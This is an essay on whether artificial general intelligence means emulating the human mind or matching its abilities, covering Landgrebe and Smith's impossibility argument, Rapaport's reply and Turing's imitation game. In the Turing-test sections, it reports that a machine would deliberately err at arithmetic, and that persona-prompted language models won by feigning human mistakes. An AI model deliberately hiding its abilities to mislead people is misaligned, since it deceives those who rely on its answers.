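# Emulating the human mind or matching its abilities: what would count as artificial general intelligence

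## How emulating a mind differs from matching its abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system with abilities as broad and as strong as a human being's. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess or translating text. Researchers have argued since the late 1940s about whether anyone can build an AGI, but they do not always have the same kind of machine in mind. Some mean a machine that works the way a human mind works, while others mean any machine that can match a mind's abilities. A proof that nobody can copy the human mind in software would not rule out the second kind of machine, unless someone also showed that only a copy could match those abilities.

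The current dispute centres on *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, because human intelligence belongs to a kind of system that nobody can model well enough to run on a computer. Smith said that a way round the obstacles would take a bigger revolution in mathematics than the invention of the calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world*, 2022). The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument. More than eighteen authors contributed to a journal symposium on the book (University at Buffalo, *Cosmos+Taxis publishes symposium on the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith*). One of them, William Rapaport, a computer scientist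 at the same university, replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that a perfect copy of the mind is more than AGI needs. Landgrebe and Smith repeat in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

### Four standards and one multiplication

A person who says that a machine "does what a human does" could mean at least four things. From strictest to loosest:

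1. **Same physical process.** The machine goes through the same physical events as the human, down to the nerve cells.
2. **Same algorithm.** The machine follows the same step-by-step procedure, whatever its hardware. This is algorithmic equivalence.
3. **Same outputs for the same inputs.** The machine gives the answers the human would give, within a stated tolerance, by any method at all. This is functional equivalence.
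4. **Equal or better results.** The machine does the task as well as the human or better, even if its answers and methods differ. This is the performance standard.

Emulation, in the sense of reproducing how a system works inside, covers the first two.

The gaps between the four are easiest to see when everyone agrees on the right answer. Suppose a careful bookkeeper multiplies on paper the way schools teach it, and her only flaw is that she remembers 7 × 8 as 54 instead of 56. To multiply 47 by 86, she first multiplies 47 by 6 and correctly gets 282. Then she multiplies 47 by 8. She takes 7 × 8 to be 54, so she writes 4 and carries 5. She adds the 5 to 4 × 8 and gets 37, so the row reads 374, or 3,740 once she shifts it one place to the left. She adds the two rows and gets 4,022 instead of the correct product, 4,042.

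A machine that met the physical standard would have to go through what her neurons go through as she recalls, carries and writes. Software cannot do that literally, since a chip has no neurons. At best, it could model the state of every relevant cell. That model would answer 4,022, but it would also include much that has nothing to do with sums, such as her boredom and the itch in her elbow.

Algorithmic equivalence takes much less. A short program could work column by column as she does, using a stored times table that has 54 where 56 belongs, without representing anything about her cells. Like her, it would get 282 and 3,740 on the way to 4,022.

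Functional equivalence requires only that a program's answers be indistinguishable from the bookkeeper's, whatever method it uses. A program could multiply correctly in binary, then subtract 2 times the place values of the two digits wherever a 7 in one number is multiplied by an 8 in the other. In 47 × 86, the 7 is in the units place and the 8 is in the tens place, so the program subtracts 20 from 4,042 and prints 4,022. A program that looked up her answers in a list of all 8,100 products of two-digit numbers would do equally well over that range.

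A pocket calculator prints 4,042. It meets the performance standard but fails the other three. The bookkeeper gets 644 of the 8,100 two-digit products wrong, about 8 percent, and the calculator disagrees with her on all of them. These disagreements count against the calculator as a functional equivalent, because an equivalent has to reproduce her mistakes. They count in its favor as a better performer, which has to avoid at least some of those mistakes.

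A looser tolerance does not close this gap, because it still measures distance from her answers rather than from the correct ones. Her two-digit answers are always off by less than 4 percent, so if 4 percent is close enough, the calculator counts as her functional equivalent. But so does a machine that lowers each of her answers by 3 percent, which no firm would want to use.

### Simulating, emulating and being equivalent

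The usual words for these standards are "simulation" and "emulation", and people use both loosely. Rapaport tries to define them precisely, using a function f that gives an agent's output for each input. One agent simulates another's f-behaviour if and only if it also computes f, by any method. It emulates the other's f-behaviour if and only if it computes f "exactly" as the other does, for instance with the same algorithm and perhaps even the same data structures. Rapaport admits that this is still vague and treats the two as ends of a spectrum. For example, two programs that sort a list by different methods do the same thing if we compare only their outputs, but different things if we compare their steps, so somebody has to decide how finely to compare them.

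Whether the calculator simulates the bookkeeper depends on what f stands for. If f is what she writes down, it includes her 644 wrong answers, and the calculator does not simulate her. If f is the true product, the calculator computes it and she only comes close. So anyone who defines f as what the human is supposed to do, rather than what the human does, is applying the performance standard but calling it simulation. This is harmless in arithmetic, but less so in conversation or child-rearing, where there is no agreed list of right answers to serve as f. There, anyone who applies the performance standard has to say what makes one result better than another.

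Rapaport also quotes Landgrebe and Smith's definitions of simulation and emulation. They define a simulation as a model that imitates how a process unfolds over time, so that someone who enters data about its initial state can infer data about its final state. An emulation uses one entity to imitate the behaviour of another. Rapaport concludes that these notions match his own, in which simulation concerns inputs and outputs, and emulation also includes what happens between them.

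That reading is doubtful, because Landgrebe and Smith mention the unfolding of a process only in their definition of simulation. Their definition of emulation mentions only behaviour, which a machine can mimic without copying any inner step. If we take that definition literally, the program with the correction rule emulates the bookkeeper, though in Rapaport's sense it only simulates her.

Landgrebe and Smith's usage elsewhere does not settle what they mean by "emulation". They write that a universal Turing machine "simulates" other Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of instructions, and a universal one reads another machine's table from its tape and carries out those instructions. Rapaport fairly objects that this is a standard example of emulation. In another paper, *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith call a weather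 forecast a "partial emulation" of the weather. But a forecast takes data about today and yields data about tomorrow, which is close to their definition of a simulation. The example does show that they think emulation comes in degrees, so using the word does not by itself commit them to a perfect copy.

Computing has a tidier definition of emulation. The international standard ISO 24765:2017, as quoted on Schneider Electric's *emulation* page, defines it as one data processing system imitating another so that it accepts the same data, executes the same programs and achieves the same results. For example, emulation software lets a new laptop run an old console's games. This is roughly how Rapaport uses the word, and it does not require the laptop to match the console's circuits.

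Cognitive science distinguishes between weak and strong equivalence, terms that go back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by running the same program. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a message in a University of Southampton discussion archive, explains that Pylyshyn wanted a theory of the mind to match the mind's program exactly, including its internal states, but considered the hardware irrelevant.

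Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted on the stronger relation because they wanted to explain people, not replace them. In a paper for a conference in Pylyshyn's honour, Harnad (2005) writes that Pylyshyn started from the position that researchers had no idea how the mind did anything but knew that computation could do just about everything. Cognitive science has to explain the process by which a bookkeeper multiplies 47 by 86 and reaches her own answer, not why the product is 4,042.

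That process is hard to identify because rival theories can predict the same answers and differ only in the steps. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn held that the main evidence for choosing among them is "relative complexity," meaning whether the problems that take the program more work also take people more work. The bookkeeper's method needs four single-digit products to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers and nine for a pair of three-digit numbers. If she works that way, her times should increase with the number of products.

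Comparing a program's algorithm with a person's requires knowing which steps are basic. Pylyshyn, in *Computation and cognition* (1980, online 2010), separates the algorithms a mind runs from its "functional architecture", the fixed equipment that runs them. As LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* explains, that architecture supplies the primitive operations from which algorithms are built, and a researcher needs separate evidence that a given step is one of them. For example, a bookkeeper multiplying by hand might recall "seven eights" in one step, or recite the table up from seven ones. If a program writes the same rows of working but gets the products differently, whether it runs the same algorithm depends on which she does.

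The terms "strong equivalence" and "weak equivalence" cover only the middle two of the four standards. The physical standard is stricter than strong equivalence, and the performance standard is looser than weak equivalence because a machine that outperforms a person is not equivalent to that person. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, discusses weak equivalence together with the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. A machine can fail this test by being better at arithmetic than a person would be.

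This missing term may be why people often say "functionally equivalent" when they mean "as good". Rapaport writes that the goal of AGI is surely not to recreate the human brain but to create something functionally equivalent to it. He later writes, crediting his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro, that human-level intelligence covers a range and that an AGI need only get within it. These requirements differ because a machine can fall within the human range without giving the same answers as any human.

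A machine can only be equivalent to a particular person. Rapaport raises this as an objection to detailed emulation, since there is no generic brain to copy. The same problem arises for functional equivalence if we take it literally. A second bookkeeper might think that 6 × 9 is 56, and no machine can match both bookkeepers on that sum. It seems fairest to read Rapaport as holding the performance standard all along.

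"Simulation" is also used in different senses. Maguire, Moser and Maguire, in *Are people smarter than machines?* (2020), want the debate to move from emulation, which they consider ill-defined, to simulation, and they give as an example the question of how useful machines can be at particular tasks. A machine can be useful in this way without computing the same function as a person. The philosopher Jack Copeland describes a much stronger sense, reported on Grinnell College's page *Another Objection to the Turing Test*, in which a simulation is exactly like the original except that somebody made it in an unusual way, as with coal made in a laboratory. Such coal burns, unlike a fire simulated on a computer. Two sides arguing about whether a "simulated" mind would be a mind may therefore be discussing different cases.

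### Emulation as the goal and emulation as the means

Somebody who says that AGI requires an emulation of the human mind may be making either of two claims.

Someone who says that artificial general intelligence requires emulating the human mind may mean one of two things. They may be defining success as emulation, in which case a machine that did everything people do, as well or better, but by a different method would still have failed. Or they may define success as having the same abilities, but think the only way to achieve it is to copy the human mind, the one system known to have them.

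A claim about what a machine can do needs different support from a claim about what counts as calculating, and it is refuted in a different way. If someone once believed that only a copy of a clerk could multiply reliably, the first good calculating machine proved them wrong. But no number of such machines would refute someone who holds that a process counts as *calculating* only if it works the way a clerk does. Only an argument about what calculating is, or about why anyone should care how it happens, could change that person's mind.

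Landgrebe and Smith officially treat emulation as the means of building AGI, not as part of its definition. They define AGI as an AI with intelligence equal to or greater than that of humans, or one that can cope with the problems of the surrounding world about as adequately as humans do. They add that the people who fund AGI research want something useful, which for those funders means a machine at least as competent as people in the world people live in. They then introduce the premise that a software emulation of the "human neurocognitive system" is "the only way" to engineer such a machine.

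In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) set the bar for machine intelligence at the level of an insect, a standard they take from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The machine must move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to keep itself alive and reproduce. This test is demanding, but it measures what the machine can do, so a robot with nothing like an ant's nervous system could in principle pass it.

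Some of their wording suggests the other claim. The book's introduction describes the advocates of AGI as hoping for a computer that can "emulate and indeed exceed" all expressions of human intelligence, among which it counts consciousness, feelings and the will. If AGI must include those, good performance alone is not enough. The word "emulate" is also ambiguous. To emulate an ability can just mean to equal it, as a young pianist hopes to emulate an older one, whereas to emulate an organ means to reproduce how it works. The premise about the only way to create AGI uses the word in both contexts, calling for an emulation of the neurocognitive system and ruling out strategies that would work "without emulating human intelligence". If emulating human intelligence means equalling it, such strategies do not aim at AGI by definition, and rejecting them requires no further argument. But if it means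 reproducing how the mind works, most AI researchers would say they are following a strategy of the kind the premise rules out.

The 2026 paper supplies a reason to take the official statement at its word. In answer to an argument that physics allows a computer to simulate any brain, Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. If copying a mind were the whole of success, an exact copy would have succeeded, and there would be nothing left to complain of. (The remark creates a difficulty of its own, since the person whose brain it was presumably got by in that environment.)

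Rapaport's best-known objection is that emulating the brain may be a way to reach the goal of AI but is not the goal itself. This is a relevant reply to the claim about goals, but Landgrebe and Smith could accept all of it, since their definition of AGI does not make emulation the goal. They cannot accept his next remark, that there may be other ways to get there. Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* usefully separates the book's "argument from emulation" from its "argument from coping". A machine that coped as well as people do without copying them would meet the book's own definition of AGI and refute its premise that emulation is the only way.

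## The case that general intelligence requires a model of the human mind

The book's definition of AGI includes a machine that either matches human intelligence or copes about as well as people do. This definition alone does not require copying a human mind, so Landgrebe and Smith need further premises to reach their conclusion.

Landgrebe and Smith made a similar concession about biology before they wrote the book. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they accept that something without our kind of DNA and neurons could hold a convincing conversation. They think anything with real intentions could evolve this ability, given enough time and environmental pressure, if it could modify itself much as inherited changes modified our ancestors over some three million years. This leaves room for minds unlike ours, though it offers engineers little encouragement.

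Their definitions vary a little. In 2019 they described AGI as computers that behave in a way that mimics human intelligence, which sounds more like a requirement that AGI resemble human intelligence. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, defines it as the capacity to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. It seems fairest to hold them to the book's definition, since it fits their main argument.

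### From the brain to the missing model

Rapaport quotes the book's premises from its opening pages. Put in order, they are:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human brain and central nervous system.
2. The only way to engineer technology with comparable intelligence is to write software that emulates that system.
3. To write such software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
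4. Nobody can obtain such a model of a complex system.

If all four premises are true, nobody can engineer an AGI. Landgrebe and Smith mention only the brain's complexity and the limits of mathematical models in their summary of the book. Without the premises about emulation and prediction, however, a fact about brains does not imply a limit on machines.

They want the conclusion to be as firm as a law of physics. The University at Buffalo announcement of the book compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. A physicist can reject a design for such a machine without looking at its gears, and Landgrebe and Smith think they can reject designs for AGI in the same way. By "mathematical impossibility" they mean that nobody can find a solution to a mathematically specified problem, for reasons that mathematicians can know in advance. (Rapaport doubts that they have shown anything so strong.)

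This argument allows the mind to be entirely physical. Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists in their 2026 paper. They claim that nobody can know a brain's workings well enough to compute them, not that the workings would be uncomputable if known. Simulating a brain from the physics up would require the governing equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. A faster computer would not help, because it would still need an algorithm that implements a model of the brain, and that model is missing.

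The model they have in mind is "adequate and synoptic", which Simon explains as making predictions accurate enough for the task at hand and covering the system as a whole. Smith uses "predicting" to include generating. When a chatbot replies to a question, he counts the reply as a prediction in the mathematical sense, because the chatbot computes an output from an input.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist and are useful, such as large language models, which model mostly correct syntax. They argue that parts are not enough because intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working, as we can see when drugs or a psychiatric illness disturb only some of the brain's functions. This is decent evidence that a human brain depends on its parts working together, but much weaker evidence that a machine built differently would need a counterpart for each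 of those parts.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that emulation is the only way to achieve general intelligence. This premise may be clearest when read as a conclusion reached by ruling out the alternatives.

An engineer could try to build intelligence without emulating a mind by writing the rules by hand, training a program on data, or setting up conditions in which intelligence might evolve. Landgrebe and Smith argue that all three approaches run into the same problem with complex systems. Handwritten rules need equations for these systems, and training needs representative data, which they say is never available for complex systems.

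The philosopher David Chalmers has defended the evolutionary route, arguing that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce it too. In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive and reproduce, or how to mimic evolutionary pressure outside artificial settings such as a Petri dish. They add that evolution is more complex than the intelligent life it produced, so emulating intelligence directly would be easier than emulating evolution.

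The 2021 paper also contains a version of the argument that does not involve copying a mind. In this version, an intelligent machine has to act in a world full of complex systems, such as weather, traffic and other people. To act well, it would need to predict these systems, and nobody can give it a model that can. Simon treats this as background to the book's main argument, but it may be stronger. If it works, it rules out a machine with a mind completely unlike ours as well as one that imitates a human.

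### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith divide systems into logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, and complex systems. They class every machine as a logic system. Smith lists the solar system, your phone and your car as logic systems. His complex systems include every organism, every family, the New York Stock Exchange and the earth's climate. He puts the Chernobyl power station on both lists, as a logic system while it ran normally and as a complex system from the power surge of 26 April 1986.

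Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems from complex systems by three properties. The first is the phase space, which is the set of all states that a system's variables can take. A logic system has a fixed set of variables, whereas a complex system gains new ones, as when a child learns to walk, swim or play tag. Second, a logic system is ergodic in its main functions, which means roughly that its long-run averages are a reliable guide to its behavior. Third, a logic system behaves the same way wherever it is. The planets would keep their orbits, for example, if the solar system were moved a few light weeks closer to Alpha Centauri.

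Whether something counts as a logic system or a complex system depends on what one is asking about it. A steam engine is a logic system if the question concerns its pistons, but a complex system if the question concerns the energy dissipating in its boiler. The classification doesn't depend on size. Landgrebe and Smith call GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with some 175 billion parameters, complicated but not complex, because it is still one fixed algorithm.

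The book gives complex systems seven features, which Simon summarises along these lines:

1. Evolutionary character: elements come and go, new types appear, and the system's boundaries shift.
2. Element-dependent interactions: different elements do different jobs, and the jobs can change.
3. Force overlay: the basic physical forces act on the system together.
4. Non-ergodicity: averages over the system's possible states do not predict the path it will take.
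5. Drivenness: a reliable supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
6. Context-dependence: the line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving.
7. Chaos: small differences at the start can become large ones later.

Landgrebe and Smith count a system as complex if it has even one of these features, and they think human intelligence has all seven.

### Why past data would mislead

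Non-ergodicity does most of the work in the 2026 paper. A process X(t) is ergodic if its average over one long history equals its average over all possible histories:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics to illustrate how this equation fails. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the gamble seems to pay 5 percent a round. But a player who stays in will win about as often as she loses, and a win followed by a loss multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5 percent.

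Suppose a great many people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds. Their average wealth should be about $13,000 because a few have become very rich, but the median player has about 52 cents, and roughly 86 percent have lost money. Advice based only on the average would be bad for nearly all of them.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that the gamble is much simpler than the systems they have in mind. Its two multipliers never change, so anyone who knows them can calculate both averages. They say real complex systems have no such recurrent patterns.

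They connect this to machine learning through two formulas. Developers train a model f on n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct output yᵢ. A loss function ℓ says how bad each error is. Training makes the average loss on these examples, called the empirical risk, as small as possible:

R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

What users care about is the true risk, meaning the loss they should expect on new cases drawn from a distribution D:

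R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

For example, if a spam filter misfiles one email in a hundred, and each misfiled email counts as a loss of 1, its empirical risk is 0.01. That is a good estimate of how it will do next month only if next month's emails resemble the ones used to train and test it. Landgrebe and Smith use D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀ to describe a model used in situations its training did not cover, where D₀ is the training distribution and D₁ is the distribution in use. In that case, a low empirical risk does not guarantee that the model will perform well.

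Spam filters do run into this problem. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, give it as the reason the filters need retraining so often. They still consider spam a good subject for machine learning, because people sort their email in a repetitive way and are motivated to do it well. They contrast spam with the price of oil, where similar political and economic events are not reliably followed by similar prices.

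In 2026 they said that human intelligence and its surroundings are always like the oil price, so the inequality between D₁ ∪ D₀ and D₀ will always hold. We grant this for the sake of argument, including the step from "nothing guarantees success" to "the machine will fail".

If this is true, machines should do well in some settings and badly in others, and the 2021 paper gives an example of each. A missile defence system should do well because Newton's laws describe how the incoming missile moves. A self-driving car in downtown San Francisco should struggle with unusual combinations of events. A flock of birds may fly low across the road just as a child runs out after a ball, or a confused pedestrian may stumble into the traffic in thick fog. The training data may not include either case, and there are always other combinations that nobody has recorded.

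### Why dialogue is the hardest case

Landgrebe and Smith think conversation shows the problem best. They argued in 2019 that nobody can model mathematically how people behave in dialogue, so nobody can write a program that implements such a model. Since an AGI would have to be able to emulate human dialogue, they concluded that AGI is impossible. In the book, they go further and call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI.

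The AGI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel considered conversation a sufficient but not a necessary sign of general intelligence, and defined intelligence by the pursuit of complex goals in complex environments. Landgrebe and Smith object that this definition would make a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons intelligent, because it reproduces in a compost heap. Their objection fits poorly with Brooks's insect-level standard, which they later adopted in 2021, because the worm would seem to meet that too.

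Their better reason is practical, since it is hard to think of a job for an AGI that would not involve language somewhere. A robot that hauls waste has to understand a shouted warning, and a program that handles insurance claims has to understand what the claimants wrote. A machine that answers the phone has to let callers get what they want without making a special effort to be understood.

They see three obstacles to modelling dialogue. Dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. It varies as much as human culture does, so no collection of recordings could be large enough. And much of what speakers mean goes unsaid, so even a complete record of their words would leave out what a machine most needs to learn.

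In one of their examples, Mary and Jack are talking, and in the seventh round Mary says something that makes sense only in light of a remark from the third. Her comment reminds Jack of an experience she knows nothing about, and he answers with that in mind. His answer makes sense to him but surprises her. A model with the Markov property, in which the next step depends only on the present one, would have lost the remark from round three. A model with a longer memory could keep it, but Jack's interpretation of Mary's words is what links her comment to his answer, and no transcript contains that interpretation or his private experience.

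Interpreting silences is another difficulty. If Jack stops talking, he may be finished, or inviting Mary to change the subject, or waiting for her to give in. She judges which from a lifetime of dealing with people and from what she wants out of the conversation. Landgrebe and Smith say that a machine has no such experience and wants nothing from a conversation.

They contrast this with Go, a board game in which players capture stones and surround territory. A program can learn Go by reinforcement learning, playing millions or even billions of games and keeping what scores well, because a computer can do the scoring. Nobody knows how to score a conversation in the same way. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce used the number of turns per session, but that measure would also reward a speaker for prolonging a conversation the other person wants to end.

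Landgrebe and Smith's evidence about chatbots is now badly out of date and is little guide to the systems of 2026. They complained of bland replies such as "I don't know" and noted that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, got only 4.1 percent of the questions right on a question-answering test. But they meant their argument to cover future systems too, so it has to be judged on their claims about models and data.

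It also matters whether the machine has to match human abilities or emulate human behaviour. Their first criterion for convincing dialogue, that a human can pursue her aims in it at any length without making allowances for a machine, is a performance standard. But they also write that the machine would need the same range of reactions as people have, including misunderstandings, mistakes and the slurred words of a drunk, which is closer to a standard of emulation. The enormous variety of human conversation is a greater obstacle to a machine that must respond as Jack would than to one that only has to give Mary a sensible answer.

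### Intelligence as a response to something new

Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of "intelligence" from the German philosopher Max Scheler. He held that a living organism behaves intelligently when it responds in a meaningful and fitting way to a situation that is new both to it and to its species. It must do so suddenly, without trial and error and independently of any earlier attempts at the problem.

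Suppose a babysitter finds a small boy with his head stuck between two banisters, a problem she has never seen before. She looks at him for a moment, then fetches cooking oil from the kitchen to free him. This is roughly what Scheler means by intelligence, though other people have met the problem before. She would not have shown it if she had freed the boy by pulling him in twenty directions until one worked.

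The definition closely fits the argument about data, because nobody could have collected examples of a situation that is new to the whole species. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They think a foraging parrot that masters an unfamiliar problem at the first attempt has it too, and they say that nobody understands how the parrot does it either.

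This is why they are unimpressed by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. They readily admit that it plays Go better than any human, but they deny that it is more intelligent. They argue that it cannot find new solutions to unfamiliar problems, and "intelligence" seems to them the wrong word given what we know about how such algorithms work.

The complaint about new problems concerns what AlphaGo can do, so a program that solved unfamiliar problems would answer it. But no success would answer the complaint about how the algorithm works, so that complaint rests on a process standard. Scheler's definition covers both ability and process, since it requires a fitting response and restricts how the organism may arrive at one.

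Scheler's definition of intelligence applies to living organisms, so read literally, it rules out computers from the start. Landgrebe and Smith would then need no mathematics to show that machines cannot be intelligent. It is more charitable to read the definition as describing a kind of behaviour that a machine might in principle show. Even so, it bears on only half of their definition of AGI. A machine that needed an enormous amount of practice to cope as well as people do might fail Scheler's test and still be an AGI by the book's wording.

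### What the second edition adds

Smith says the second edition keeps the core argument unchanged and adds replies to people such as Chalmers and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had claimed that AGI was already here or would arrive soon. Landgrebe and Smith also give the status of physics its own chapter. The most relevant addition here is the material on practical intelligence, which they say operates below the level of consciousness, governs most of what people do and supports the more intellectual kind.

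Philosophers usually call this "knowing how", as opposed to "knowing that". English speakers, for instance, pronounce the "th" in "this" differently from the "th" in "thing", though few could state the rule or have even noticed the difference. Smith draws mainly on Michael Polanyi, who thought that science itself depends on such tacit knowledge. Polanyi described novice radiologists listening to an expert talk about an X-ray image. At first they can't see what he is talking about, and they don't fully understand his words until they begin to see it. They need the image and the expert together, which is why Polanyi thought a pupil has to learn such skills from a master in person.

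Landgrebe and Smith had already argued that recordings of complex systems are unrepresentative. They also argue that relevant training data for practical intelligence could never be made available. A machine cannot learn what people know from their writing if they cannot put that knowledge into words.

Smith borrows a list of tasks from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to show how much of life depends on this kind of knowledge. In 2024 Marcus offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet that AI would not manage certain ordinary tasks by the end of 2025, and Musk did not take it. The tasks included driving reliably in an unfamiliar place, learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails, babysitting in a strange house and looking after an elderly or infirm person. Smith adds others, such as settling a dispute and commanding a special forces squadron.

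The list is good, but it does not fit well with Scheler's view. People learn to ride mountain bikes by trial and error, falling off as they practise. If practice disqualifies AlphaGo, it should also disqualify the cyclist. The list makes more sense as a test of coping, which a machine would pass if it kept the children safe by any method.

A machine might also acquire some of this knowledge as people do, by practising instead of reading. A robot that practises produces its own data, so the claim that no training data could exist does not obviously rule this out. Landgrebe and Smith have a better reply, which they gave about conversation in 2019, that reinforcement learning works only where a computer can score each attempt. A computer can easily score a fall from a bicycle, but it is much harder to score an afternoon spent looking after somebody's frail and irritable father.

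## The case for judging machines by what they can do

People mostly judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do. A teacher can find out whether a pupil has understood a poem by asking about it, without knowing how the pupil's brain works. Supporters of the performance standard want to judge machines in the same way. The classic defence is *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in which the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a question about a game.

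### Turing's imitation game

In the original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. In most later versions, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

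Because the questions and answers in Turing's test are typed, physical differences between people and machines don't affect the result. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for losing beauty contests, just as he would not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything, and the paper's sample questions cover a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

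The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this rule would mean that the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, examiners use oral exams to find out whether a student understands something or has only learnt it by heart. Turing imagined a machine answering such questions about its own sonnet, explaining that "a spring day" would not scan in place of "a summer's day" and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. If a machine could keep this up, Turing thought, Jefferson would not call it an easy contrivance.

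This is probably the best argument for the performance standard, because people who reject it for machines still rely on it for everyone else. (A critic can answer that other people also have brains like ours, which gives us a second reason to think that they understand what they say.)

Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, yet nobody would conclude that he could not think. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well. The game can therefore provide evidence of intelligence, but not of its absence.

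On this answer, a machine as able as any person would still fail the game if it were bad at disguise. Its replies must be ones that some person might plausibly type, and a reply can be too good to qualify. The machine does not have to match any particular person, nor use the same algorithm as a person, since the interrogator never sees its workings.

In one of the sample questions, for example, the witness is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he writes that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. The pocket calculator that outperformed the bookkeeper would lose this game because its arithmetic is too accurate. To win, a machine must be able to do the tasks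 and also hide how well it does them, but only the first ability is useful to somebody who wants the work done.

Another passage bears on Landgrebe and Smith's premise that engineers need a model that predicts the mind's behaviour. Turing accepted that the nervous system is continuous, whereas a digital computer moves in discrete steps. He compared the nervous system with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which was used for some kinds of calculation. Suppose an interrogator asks the analyser for the value of π. A digital computer could not predict the exact figure the analyser would print, but it could choose 3.14 with a probability of 0.55, 3.15 with 0.19, 3.13 with 0.15, and 3.12 or 3.16 more rarely. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

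Giving the right sort of answer is therefore easier than predicting the exact answer. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that Turing knew roughly how an analyser errs, but nobody knows what spread of replies a machine should aim for in a conversation.

### Language models in the game

Language models can now pass a short version of the game. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a service that pays research participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was the person. After exclusions, they analysed 1,023 games. They later repeated the experiment with new participants and a fixed time of 15 minutes.

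Some models received only a basic prompt telling them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the human; random guessing would give 50 percent.

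| System | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | not tested |

Turing's paper forecast that by around the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. People sometimes quote this figure as the test's pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was not the criterion.

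The persona prompt gave GPT-4.5 no new knowledge of mathematics or history, yet the model's win rate rose from 36 to 73 percent with it. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. One of their most reliable reasons for a verdict was that a witness did not know something an AI would know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by displaying knowledge. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game is now better understood as a test of humanlikeness than as a direct test of intelligence.

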